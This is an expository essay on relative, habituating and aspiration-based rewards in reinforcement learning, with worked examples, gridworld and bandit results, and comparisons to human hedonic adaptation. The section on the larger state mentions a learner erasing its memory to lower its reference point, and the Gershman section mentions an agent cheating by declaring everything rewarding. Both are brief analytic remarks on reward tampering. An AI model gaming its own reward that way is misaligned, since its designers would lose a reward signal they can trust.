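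Forecasting shows a clearer distortion. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a model's score is minus the squared error of its forecast. Near the correct forecast of 0.8, raising the forecast slightly adds 0.4 to the score per unit of change when the event happens and subtracts 1.6 when it doesn't. These effects cancel on average (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6), so the forecast stays at 0.8. But the scores within a group are also four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the spread makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong, and the upward push comes four times as often, so the forecast moves towards certainty. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that GRPO produces overconfidence about uncertain outcomes, and attributes a policy-dependent bias to this division.

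Other work finds smaller or more conditional effects. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the division amplifies noise when rewards are noisy and close together, but makes little practical difference in mathematics with clean right-or-wrong marks. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that, with a bonus for varied answers, the division shifts the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19. Trained models with nine billion parameters landed within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

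Even without dividing by the spread, trainers can introduce a bias by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the comparisons in the remaining groups are wrong on average, and that dividing by the spread doesn't fix this.

### When the learner can leave

Subtracting even a constant baseline from the reward itself can change what a learner chooses when a task can end, as the maze-runner showed. Suppose a learner can stay where it is and receive 0.1 on every step forever, or leave, receive 0.5 once, and end the task. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is more than 0.5, so the learner stays. Subtracting 0.2 from each reward makes staying worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1 and leaving worth 0.3, so the learner leaves.

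The baseline lowered the value of staying by 2 but the value of leaving by only 0.2, because it is subtracted at every step until the learner leaves. If the subtraction of 0.2 per step continued after the learner left, leaving would be worth 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5, and staying would again be better by 0.5. This is why a constant shift in reward doesn't change the best choice in a task that never ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the same is true when every course of action takes equally long. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating a finished task as one that continues forever with zero reward, so that the zero point has a definite meaning.

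People who quit a job usually keep comparing their income with their old salary, so for them the comparison continues after the task ends.

### Rewarding changes instead of levels

Some baselines that move with the learner are safer than a constant one. Give each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, and on every step add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward. In the discounted total, each later score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first score is left:

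$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy that starts in the same state loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their theorem and adds that, if the task can end, the score should be zero when it does.

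The prediction error has exactly this form, with the learner's predictions as the scores. A learner rewarded with its prediction errors would therefore keep the same goal as long as its predictions stayed fixed. If the predictions keep improving, familiar successes earn no reward, and the learner starts to seek outcomes it still underestimates. Gershman recommends this goal for some agents.

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) presents a biological version of this result. Its agent has a set point for quantities such as energy and is rewarded only for moving closer to that point. Going from very hungry to slightly hungry brings a reward, but staying slightly hungry brings none. The proof shows that maximising this reward amounts to minimising discomfort over time, so the agent aims to stay near its set point even though it is rewarded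 only for improvements.

### A reference point that drifts

A habituating reward is measured from a reference point $h$ that moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards each reward $R$:

$$\text{felt}_t = R_t - h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + a\,(R_t - h_t)$$

An extra unit of reward today makes today's feeling better by 1. It also raises tomorrow's reference point by $a$, and this rise then fades, leaving $a(1-a)$ the day after, $a(1-a)^2$ the day after that, and so on. The discounted sum of these later letdowns is

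$$a\gamma + a(1-a)\gamma^2 + a(1-a)^2\gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{a\gamma}{1-\gamma+a\gamma}$$

Subtracting this from 1 leaves $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+a\gamma)$. Since this holds for every unit of reward, whenever it arrives, the whole felt total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(R_t-h_t) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+a\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t \;-\; \frac{h_0}{1-\gamma+a\gamma}$$

The last term depends only on the learner's starting reference point, which no policy can change. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $a = 0.1$, the factor in front of the ordinary total is 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. Adaptation therefore removes most of the reward the learner collects, but it shrinks every policy's ordinary total by the same proportion, so the ranking of policies is unchanged.

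If the earner's raise from 40,000 to 50,000 is permanent and 10,000 counts as one unit, a fixed-reward learner gains 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100. The habituating earner gains 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a discounted total of 9.2. Both would choose the raise, and both would choose a raise of two units over a raise of one. Adding a fixed part to the reward, as Dubey and colleagues do, increases the habituating earner's total but keeps the ranking.

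The factor also depends on how patient the learner is. It is 53% when $\gamma = 0.9$ and shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A very patient learner on this treadmill therefore gains almost nothing from any policy, but it still ranks the policies exactly as a fixed-reward learner would.

In a related result from economics, *An Isomorphism Between Asset Pricing Models With and Without Linear Habit Formation* (Schroder and Skiadas, 2002) shows how to mechanically convert solutions for investors without habits into solutions for investors whose satisfaction depends on how far their spending exceeds a habitual level. The economist John Cochrane points out in his *habit and utility notes* that if a person's own habit changes the value of all extra spending by the same proportion, it doesn't affect market prices, but it can still greatly affect which policies are good for people. Similarly,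 you couldn't tell from the two earners' choices that one of them gets eleven times as much out of the same raise.

### What the result assumes

The derivation needs a task that never ends, because otherwise the learner can avoid later disappointments. Suppose a career lasts three years, without discounting, and each year's pay feels good or bad compared with the year before. Someone who previously earned 40,000 and now earns 60,000, 50,000 and 40,000 feels +20, −10 and −10 (in thousands), which sum to zero. With 40,000, 40,000 and 55,000, the total is +15, although the person earns 15,000 less overall. If the comparisons stop at retirement, only the final salary matters. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments even when they received less money in total. This preference fits a relative reward, although people may have other reasons for it.

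Whether the learner adapts to everything at the same rate also matters. Suppose a new job adds one unit of reward per step through higher pay but takes away 0.2 per step through a longer commute. A fixed-reward learner gains 100 from the pay, loses 20 from the commute, and takes the job. A learner that adapts to the pay as before but never to the commute gains only 9.2 from the pay, still loses 20, and should refuse. In the German panel, people adapted to marriage within a few years, but men didn't adapt to unemployment. Uneven adaptation is probably the most important way that human hedonic treadmills change what is worth choosing.

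The felt total includes every future letdown, so it is the value a learner would use if it foresaw its own adaptation. Suppose the raise requires an immediate effort that feels as bad as losing 30 units and doesn't change the reference point. A learner with foresight compares 30 with 9.2 and turns the raise down. A learner that expects its reference point to stay the same compares 30 with 100 and accepts, as a fixed-reward learner would. Brickman and Campbell's strivers wrongly believe that the next achievement will be different, so they behave much like fixed-reward learners and are repeatedly disappointed.

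Finally, feelings have to be proportional to the distance from the reference point. Prospect theory's value function is not proportional to that distance, because it is curved and has a kink at zero.

### Losses that count double

The kink alone can change the learner's goal. Suppose losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), $\gamma = 0.9$, and the reference point catches up completely after each step ($a = 1$). A learner that has been receiving nothing is offered a single bonus of 1. If it accepts, it gets a reward of +1 when the bonus arrives. On the next step it receives nothing again, which is now a loss of 1 relative to its new reference point. That loss counts as −2, or −1.8 after discounting. The total is −0.8, so the learner refuses the bonus. With λ = 1 the total would be +0.1, and the learner would accept.

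The bonus is still a net loss when adaptation is slower. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $a = 0.1$, the later letdowns are smaller but there are more of them. They add up to 0.91, or 1.82 after doubling, so the total is again about −0.8.

The learner is more willing to accept lasting improvements. In the first example, a permanent raise of 1 counts as +1 with no later loss, so the learner accepts it. It accepts a temporary raise only if the raise lasts at least seven steps, because discounting has then shrunk the eventual loss enough for the gain to outweigh it. A fixed-reward learner would accept a raise of any length. The loss-averse learner therefore has a different goal, since it will give up reward to avoid ups and downs.

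Hardly anyone turns down a one-off bonus for fear that next month will feel worse without it. People may not foresee the letdown, they may save the money, or λ may be close to 1 for modest sums. They may also value the money itself. If the fixed and relative rewards have equal weight, the bonus is worth 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, so the learner takes it. People probably lie between these extremes, giving up some reward for stability but not all of it.

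### The same learner with a larger state

A reward for pay rises becomes an ordinary function of the state once the state includes last year's salary. The same is true of every relative reward above, including the loss-averse one, once the state includes $h$. The rule for updating $h$ is then part of how states change.

Humans and fixed-reward learners therefore differ only in which facts their reward depends on, and are not mathematically different kinds of learner. A standard algorithm could learn to refuse the bonus if its state included a record of recent pay. Without that record, it would sometimes receive +1 and sometimes −1 for the same salary, and nothing in its state would explain the difference.

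In an endless task, a learner that habituates to rewards can make all the same choices as one whose reward is fixed, provided that all rewards fade at the same rate and losses get no extra weight. Evidence that people adapt therefore doesn't by itself show that their goals differ from those of a machine with a fixed reward. Their goals could diverge if people weigh losses more heavily than gains, adapt to some rewards faster than others, or face an end point, such as a final year of work.

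The larger state also gives the learner something new to control, the reference point. Lowering the starting reference point by one unit raises the felt total as much as adding a unit of reward on every step forever. So far, only rewards have moved the reference point. If the learner found a direct way to lower it, such as erasing its memory of higher past rewards, it would have a strong reason to do so. The can-collecting robot has no such reason, because forgetting yesterday's cans wouldn't increase its reward for today's.

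## Why evolution or a designer might make reward relative

In an endless task, a reward that habituates evenly leads to the same best choices as a fixed reward, so the purpose of habituation isn't obvious. Economists and computer scientists have suggested two. A moving reference point may help a creature with a coarse sense of better and worse tell its present options apart, and a relative reward may make a slow learner explore more.

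### Ten steps of feeling

The economists Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument. Their example is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She can see the trees and dangers around her, but natural selection could not have given her instructions for every such situation, so she inherits feelings about results instead. She follows the plan she expects to make her happiest. Her happiness has a minimum and a maximum, perhaps because a brain has a limited number of neurons. If the expected happiness of two plans is too similar, she can't tell them apart and picks at random.

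The argument needs both limits. If happiness had no ceiling, her response to fruit could be steep enough to make every difference noticeable, and if she could detect any difference, however small, a shallow response would be enough. With both limits, a response that is steep for some hauls has to be nearly flat for others, so making it steep for hauls she will never see is a waste.

A scale with ten steps shows how much this can matter. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, review a model in which the creature notices only which step an outcome falls on. Suppose the forager compares two fruit patches at a time, goes to the one on the higher step, and tosses a coin if both are on the same step. If $p_i$ is the share of patches on step $i$, she picks the worse patch with probability

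$$P(\text{error}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \cdots + p_{10}^2\right)$$

Her chance of making a mistake is smallest when each of the ten steps covers an equal share of the patches. If patches are equally likely to yield any amount from 0 to 10 kilos, the steps should divide at 1 kilo, 2 kilos and so on, and she makes a mistake 5% of the time.

Now she moves to richer land, where each patch yields as much as the best of five patches did before.

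| | Old land | Richer land, old scale | Richer land, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest dividing line | 1 kg | 1 kg | 6.3 kg |
| Highest dividing line | 9 kg | 9 kg | 9.8 kg |
| Step for a haul of 5.5 kg | 6th | 6th | 1st |
| Average step | 5.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Chance of picking the worse patch | 5% | 14% | 5% |

On the old scale, 41% of the new patches fall on the top step, where she can't tell them apart. Once the dividing lines have moved, she makes as few mistakes as before, but her average feeling returns to where it started. A haul that used to be slightly above average now feels as bad as any haul can. More fruit never feels worse than less on either scale, so when she chooses between known hauls, moving the lines makes her choices more accurate without changing what she aims for.

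A brain could find the right dividing lines without knowing any statistics. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, propose that whenever an outcome lands on a step, the lines on either side of that step move slightly closer together. Steps where outcomes land often become narrower and the others widen, and if the moves are small enough, outcomes end up landing on every step almost equally often. Larger moves make adaptation faster but less precise, so adaptation should be faster where circumstances change more often.

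The scale also lags behind a steady trend. When income keeps rising, each new payment tends to land on a higher step than the same amount will once the scale has caught up. A rising income can therefore feel better on average than a falling one, even if the falling one is higher throughout. This may partly explain why people sometimes prefer rising payments that add up to less money.

### Where the steep part should go

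Rayo and Becker's solution is more extreme than a ten-step scale. When the smallest noticeable difference in happiness is tiny, the best happiness function has a single jump from minimum to maximum. The jump is at the result the best available plan would produce on average, given everything known in advance.

Habits and envy both follow from this. If the forager's luck carries over from day to day, yesterday's haul is the best forecast of today's, so she is happy when she beats it. If the weather affects everyone, her neighbours' hauls show how good the day was, so she should compare her haul with theirs. If both are true, she should compare her improvement since yesterday with her neighbours' average improvement. A neighbour's sudden success then hurts only while it is new.

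If extreme feelings strain the body, the jump can become a smooth S-shaped curve around the reference point. This curve resembles the value function in prospect theory but is symmetrical, so it doesn't explain loss aversion.

The ten-step model counts every mistake equally. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, weights mistakes by how much is lost, and finds that feeling should rise most steeply where choices are frequent and errors are serious. Rare outcomes then get more steps than in the ten-step model, because outcomes within a wide step feel the same, and choosing the worse one can mean a large loss. If one range of outcomes is eight times as common as another, the ten-step model gives it eight times as many steps per kilo, while Netzer's gives it about four times as many ($8^{2/3}$).

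This difference changes what the theory predicts about the hedonic treadmill. If only the number of mistakes matters, average happiness returns exactly to its old level after any lasting change. With Netzer's criterion, Robson and colleagues find that it can return only part of the way, or overshoot. Partial return is closer to what the panel studies found, though the theory doesn't predict that people will get used to marriage and not to unemployment. Rayo and Becker's version predicts the same expected happiness in every period, whatever happened earlier, but German men in their fifth year without work don't fit that prediction.

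All these models assume that people feel the signal that ranks their options. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which two monkeys received unexpected amounts of juice. The responses of their dopamine neurons to different amounts followed much the same S-shaped curve as the utility researchers had inferred from the monkeys' choices. That supports a link between brain activity and choice. Robson and Robalino are more tentative about the link to pleasure, with good reason, since wanting and liking can differ.

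### Picking a reward for a limited learner

Natural selection favours offspring, but Robson and Robalino point out that people have too few offspring to learn from if offspring are their only reward. Suppose one way of life brings two children with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while another brings two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. Someone who could try each once and keep whichever did better, tossing a coin after a tie, would end up with the worse one a third of the time. An inherited liking for the better way of life avoids this mistake.

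The *optimal-reward framework*, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out in 2009, turns this thought into a design problem. A designer has an objective, such as food eaten over a lifetime, and a learner with known limitations. The designer then looks for the reward $f$ that makes this learner do best on the objective:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\middle|\; \text{the agent learns from } f\,\right]$$

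Here $r_t$ is the objective reward at step $t$, $T$ is the agent's lifetime, and the average is over the worlds it might be born into. A perfect planner would do no better with a substitute reward than with the objective reward, but for a learner that explores poorly or forgets slowly, the best $f$ can differ from the objective reward.

Dubey and colleagues used this framework to study when habituation and comparison help an agent. Their reward combines the objective reward with "Expect" (the objective reward minus the agent's earlier estimate) and "Compare" (the objective reward minus an aspiration level). They tested 1,330 combinations of weights and many aspiration levels, and tuned how fast each agent learned and how often it acted at random.

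The agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid with walls. One square holds food, worth 1 on each visit, and the shortest route to it takes about 12 steps. Two squares hold poison, worth −1, and two are sinkholes that are hard to leave. The agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every square, and all estimates start at zero. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random.

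The table gives the average amount of objective reward that the best agent of each type collected over 100 such worlds.

| World | Steps | Objective only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| The agent lands on a random square after eating | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
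| Larger grid, random square after eating | 12,500 | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison alone doubled the score in the second world, where the agent had to learn a route from every square. In the first world it also made the results more consistent, with a standard deviation of 219 against 645 for the objective reward.

### Why a standing grievance helps

Dubey and colleagues explain the result with a corridor of four squares that has food at the far end. The aspiration level is 0.95. When the agent stands on an empty square, it receives 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, so its estimate for that square falls below zero. Its estimate for the next square is still zero because it hasn't been there, so it moves on. At the food it receives 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 and stays. An agent with only the objective reward gets zero on every empty square, so it doesn't prefer new squares to old ones and wanders until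 it reaches the food by chance.

When the food moves, an agent's past success slows its adjustment. An agent with the objective reward that has settled at the food values the place at 100, because it expects a reward of 1 on every step and its discount factor is 0.99. After the food has gone, each further step there lowers the estimate by only about 0.1 if the learning rate is 0.1. Running the agents in the same corridor can show how long each one takes to abandon the place once its estimates have settled.

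| | Objective only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the place while the food is there | 100 | 5 | 1.04 |
| First reward after the food has gone | 0 | −0.95 | −1.99 |
| Value after 50 more steps there | 95 | about 0 | below 0 after about 7 steps |

"Expect" helps here because the agent is penalized twice, once for falling short of its aspirations and once for falling short of what it had come to expect. It also stops the agent from valuing the food too highly in the first place. This is the experiments' clearest case for using habituation as well as comparison.

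### Aspirations that are too high, and options that are too similar

In a larger grid of thirteen by thirteen, food is rare and comparison can hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues studied a version in which the agent always returns to the same starting square after eating. Each return brings another small negative reward, which lowers the agent's estimate of the starting square until it avoids the food that leads there. In one run, an agent next to the food had learned to take a three-step detour. Adding "Expect" prevents this, because when the agent expects a very low value at the start, getting zero is better than expected. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's lifetime also helped, raising the score from 132 to 145.

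An aspiration level can also be too low. An agent that aspires to −0.1 gets +0.1 on every empty square, so it can keep collecting reward without ever finding the food. Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's reward as its happiness, an assumption they acknowledge is simple. On that assumption, the happiest and the most miserable agents both did badly, and the best performers were moderately unhappy.

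They also tested agents on a choice between ten slot machines, over 5,000 pulls. When the machines differed clearly, agents that compared each reward with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,649, against 4,384 for agents that used the objective reward. When the best machine paid 1 on average and the others between 0.87 and 0.97, the two kinds of agent earned almost the same (4,786 and 4,792), but nearly every pull paid less than the comparing agents' aspiration level of 3.5.

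In a third version, the average payouts drifted constantly. The best agent raised its aspiration level by 0.005 on every pull and earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent using the objective reward and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration level. Its own reward kept falling. The agent resembles the people on Brickman and Campbell's treadmill, except that its rising aspirations did increase its earnings.

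### Would optimism do the same job?

The aspiration level in most of these experiments is a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, so the benefit must come from how the agent learns. A fixed-reward learner can get exactly the same benefit if it starts with optimistic value estimates.

Let $Q$ be the comparing agent's estimates and $\rho$ its aspiration level. Define a second set of estimates, $Q' = Q + \rho/(1-\gamma)$. The prediction error that the comparing agent learns from is then

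$$r - \rho + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \;=\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary prediction error for the fixed reward. Adding the same number to every estimate doesn't change which action looks best, so the two agents behave identically. The weight on "Compare" only changes the units. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the comparing agent is a fixed-reward learner that starts by valuing every action at 90, when staying at the food forever is worth 100. Every place it visits turns out worse than it had estimated, so it keeps looking.

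*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) also finds that, for learners that use neural networks, a constant shift in reward acts like a different starting estimate, and a negative shift produces curious exploration. The paper offers no theory of how large the shift should be.

Dubey and colleagues say that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting values. That may well be true of agents that also use "Expect" or whose aspirations change over time, but it can't be true of the comparison-only agent with a fixed aspiration level in the gridworlds, as long as the starting values match. The doubled score in the second world is therefore evidence that optimism helps a poor explorer, and a learner can be optimistic without a relative reward. A constant aspiration level may still be more practical for an animal, which can't list every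 future situation and give each one a high value.

On the slot machines that differed clearly, a standard exploration algorithm called UCB earned 4,876, more than any comparing agent, including one with a carefully timed rise in aspirations (4,796). UCB adds a bonus to its estimate for any machine it has seldom tried. The comparing agents beat it after a sudden reshuffle of the machines, but the standard version of UCB isn't designed for changing payouts. Dubey and colleagues argue that agents driven purely by curiosity waste time on parts of the world that don't matter, whereas comparison uses the rewards that are available. They see curiosity and comparison as complementary.

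The designers tuned the weights separately for each kind of world and apparently scored the agents on the same 100 worlds they had used for the search. The comparing agents also had an extra setting to tune. This tuning is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2,097 to 1,322, but it makes the small differences between the comparing agents less informative.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

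In all these experiments the food is the goal, and relative reward only helps the agent reach it. Gershman proposes using prediction errors to choose the goal itself. His agent can set a goal $g$, such as reaching a particular place, and then receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there. It picks the goal with the largest *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it can expect on the way. If it picked the goal with the highest value, it would choose something easy and nearby and repeat it forever.

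That sum has a simple form. Let $\hat V_g$ be the agent's current estimate of a state's value for goal $g$. While the estimates stay fixed, all but the first cancel, as the state scores did when a learner was rewarded for changes:

$$U_g(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)\big)\right] = V_g(s_0) - \hat V_g(s_0)$$

Here $V_g$ is the value the agent would actually obtain. A goal is attractive to the extent that it would turn out better than the agent now predicts.

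An artificial musician rewarded for doing better than it predicts might have three pieces to choose from. It plays a folk song perfectly, which is worth 10, and it predicts 10. It could get 8 from a half-learned sonata but predicts only 3. A concerto is too hard for it, so it would get 0 and predicts 0. The expected prediction errors are 0, 5 and 0, so it practises the sonata, whereas an agent that maximised value would play the folk song every time. As the musician improves, its prediction rises towards 8, and practising the sonata eventually brings no more reward than playing the folk song.

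Once the agent has chosen a goal, it pursues that goal just as a value-maximising agent would, because the first estimate is the same for every policy.

Gershman argues that this leads to open-ended learning, because an agent that has mastered one goal will always look for another that it doesn't yet know how to reach. He also considers a mixture that gives some weight $\alpha$ to value itself:

$$\alpha V_g + (1-\alpha)U_g = V_g - (1-\alpha)\hat V_g$$

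With $\alpha = 0.2$, the musician scores the folk song at 2 and the sonata at 5.6, so it still practises the sonata. Once it has mastered both, the folk song scores 2 and the sonata 1.6, so it goes back to the folk song. With this mixture, the agent learns while there is something to learn, then chooses the most rewarding activity it knows.

An agent that chooses its own rewards might cheat by declaring everything rewarding, but it would soon learn to predict the reward, and the prediction errors would vanish. It could also keep its predictions low by learning slowly, but Gershman argues that it would then obtain less value. He suggests that people may differ in how much weight they give to value, and so in how prone they are to this kind of self-deception.

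The proposal doesn't fully explain how the agent chooses a goal. To know that the sonata will turn out better than it predicts, the musician needs an estimate of its future skill that is separate from the prediction. Otherwise it would simply correct the prediction. Gershman says the agent must anticipate which goals will bring positive prediction errors, but he acknowledges that the framework hasn't yet been worked out as a practical algorithm. He leaves open how it would handle a vast number of possible goals, and the paper contains no simulations. The claim about open-ended learning also assumes that there will always be goals that are new but learnable.

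Gershman finds some support in how children play. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds saw pencils on a wall, some within reach and some they had to jump for. When an adult asked them to fetch a pencil, most took one within reach, but when the adult invited them to make a game of it, they preferred the ones they had to jump for. Children can't yet predict the results of a jump, but the experiment doesn't show that this uncertainty is what makes jumping fun.

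### From models to human origins

These models show that relative feelings could have been useful to creatures with certain limits. They make an evolutionary origin plausible, but none of them tests whether human feelings arose that way. Robson and colleagues say they model only the long-run result of natural selection, not the process. Rayo and Becker say their approach matters only to the extent that adaptations to hunter-gatherer life are still part of human nature. Dubey and colleagues warn against generalising from their simulations to real situations, and their agents don't plan ahead, as people can.

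The need for tuning is a particular problem for an evolutionary explanation. The best aspiration level for the comparison-only agent was 0.9 in one gridworld, 0.05 in another and 0.001 in the largest. An animal that inherited a single level would have done badly in most of them. Dubey and colleagues suggest that people could pick up their aspirations from peers, parents or culture, but their simulations don't include this.

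The two explanations also make different predictions about lasting misfortune. If feelings adjust to make the best use of a short scale, a lasting misfortune should stop hurting, because the scale shifts down to the outcomes still within reach. If dissatisfaction exists to drive exploration, it should last as long as something better might be found. The lasting unhappiness of long-term unemployed German men looks more like the second case, and the recovery of widows and widowers within a few years looks more like the first, but these interpretations were made after the fact. Robson and colleagues also expect people to adapt fastest to the things that changed most often in the past. That prediction would be a fairer test, because researchers could rank life events on that basis before looking at how quickly people get used to them.

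## Relative valuation in learners whose reward is fixed

A learner can behave as if outcomes were relative even when its reward is fixed. In the 1940s, the psychologist Leo Crespi trained rats to run along a passage for food and then changed the amount of food at the end. Rats that had been getting large rewards ran more slowly for a small one than rats that had only ever received small ones. Psychologists call this *successive contrast*. *Why animals compare the present with the past*, from the University of Bristol, reports the same effect in bees, starlings and newborn babies.

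The rats may have been disappointed because their reward depended on a reference point. In 2013, John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston offered another explanation. They worked out how an animal should forage when it doesn't know how its environment will change, and found that the best policy produces contrast effects even without reference-dependent reward. An animal used to plenty should treat a sudden shortage as temporary and rest until it passes, while one that has only known shortage should keep foraging because it has no reason to expect conditions to improve.

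### A forager with fixed payoffs

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the forager lives in one of two regions that look alike. In the good region, four days in five are rich and the rest are poor. In the bad region, the proportions are reversed. The forager can see whether today is rich or poor but not which region it lives in, and it starts out thinking that both regions are equally likely. Each rich day then multiplies the odds that it lives in the good region by 4, and each poor day divides them by 4.

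Today is poor, and the forager needs one more meal by tomorrow night. Finding a meal exposes it to predators for four hours on a poor day and one hour on a rich day. If it waits, going hungry overnight does as much harm as one extra hour of exposure. Foraging today therefore costs 4. If $p$ is the chance that tomorrow is rich, waiting costs

$$1 + p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 4 = 5 - 3p$$

so the forager should wait whenever $p$ is above one third.

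| Days so far, including today | Chance of the good region | Chance that tomorrow is rich | Cost of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rich, then 1 poor | 94% | 76% | 2.7 | Rest |
| 3 rich, then 3 poor | 50% | 50% | 3.5 | Rest |
| 3 rich, then 4 poor | 20% | 32% | 4.04 | Forage |
| 4 poor | 0.4% | 20% | 4.4 | Forage |

After three rich days and a poor one, the forager rests. After four poor days it works, although its hunger, the danger and the value of a meal are the same. It also works once a shortage that follows rich days has lasted four days. Only its forecast has changed, though an observer might say that it had got used to being poor.

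The same reasoning gives the opposite effect when conditions improve. Suppose that on a rich day the forager can gather a spare meal for tomorrow in one hour, and that carrying it is as bad as another hour of exposure, for a total of two. After three poor days and a rich one, gathering the meal tomorrow instead would take 3.3 hours on average, so the forager should gather it now. After four rich days, waiting would take 1.6 hours on average, so the forager should rest.

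Experimenters have found this positive contrast less reliably than negative contrast. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* lists possible reasons. Animals on a large reward may already be running as fast as they can, and many are wary of unfamiliar food even when it is better. The failure of some experiments to find positive contrast is therefore weak evidence against the foraging explanation.

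People's willingness to take risks also depends on their previous environment. In the experiments in *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, people were more cautious in a moderately rich environment after a rich one than after a poor one.

None of this proves that Crespi's rats had a fixed reward. They may have been making a forecast, feeling disappointed, or both. An experimenter could separate the two by making the past uninformative. If a signpost showed the forager which region it was in, its recent days would add nothing to its forecast. A contrast caused by forecasting should then vanish at once, while one caused by a relative reward would last until the reference point adjusted.

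### Agents trained without human data

If the best policy in a changing world includes contrast effects, a fixed-reward learner with a memory should acquire them after training in such a world for long enough, even without human data to copy.

Two studies support the general idea that the training world shapes how such a learner responds to experience. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), networks with memory trained on many slot-machine problems and thereby acquired a learning procedure of their own. Networks trained on machines with related payouts used the relationship and outperformed networks trained on unrelated machines. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) describes 1,000 networks trained on a choice between a predictable machine and an uncertain one, where exploring was only just worthwhile. Some explored and learned, while others never tried the uncertain machine. By the same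 logic, a network trained in the two-region world should show contrast, but one trained in a world where each day is independent of the last should not.

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a test. Its agents moved around a simulated 3D world with two patches of food. Each step inside a patch earned about 1% less reward than the one before, and entering one patch refilled the other. The rule for the reward never changed. The researchers trained twelve agents with the patches between 5 and 12 metres apart, then recorded when each agent left a patch.

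The agents left a patch after about 122 steps on average, when the reward had fallen to roughly 30% of its starting level. They stayed about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches. The reward they left behind was therefore nearly 80% larger when the patches were 6 metres apart than when they were 12 metres apart. Animals behave in much the same way. If future rewards are not discounted, the best policy is to leave when the reward from the patch falls below the average for the whole environment, so the average works like a reference point for leaving. The agents stayed about 16 steps too long by this standard, partly because they discounted future rewards.

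This is relative behaviour from a fixed reward, but it isn't successive contrast. The patches stayed the same distance apart throughout each episode, so no agent went from a rich environment to a poor one. The agents' sensors also measured distance, so an agent could have adjusted to the distance to the other patch without remembering how well it had been doing.

### Better than its neighbour

Another kind of relative valuation depends on which options a person met together. Hayes and Wedell (2023) tested it with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, which paid these amounts on average:

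| Pair | Worse machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $15 | $18 |
| Medium-low | $21 | $24 |
| Medium-high | $27 | $30 |
| High | $33 | $36 |

People first chose repeatedly between the two machines in each pair and saw what both paid. They then chose between machines from different pairs, without seeing any more payouts. These choices were revealing when the better machine from one pair paid less than the worse machine from another, such as $18 against $21. People often chose the machine that had been the better one in its pair, sometimes over one that paid $15 more.

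A formula that mixes absolute and relative value can describe this:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the payout's position between the lowest and highest payouts so far, and $x_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if the machine paid more than its partner and 0 if it paid less. The weight $\omega$ runs from 0 to 1. On a range from $15 to $36, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 3/21 and the $21 machine has 6/21. The learner prefers the $18 machine to the $21 machine when $\omega$ exceeds 1/8, and to the $33 machine when $\omega$ exceeds 5/12.

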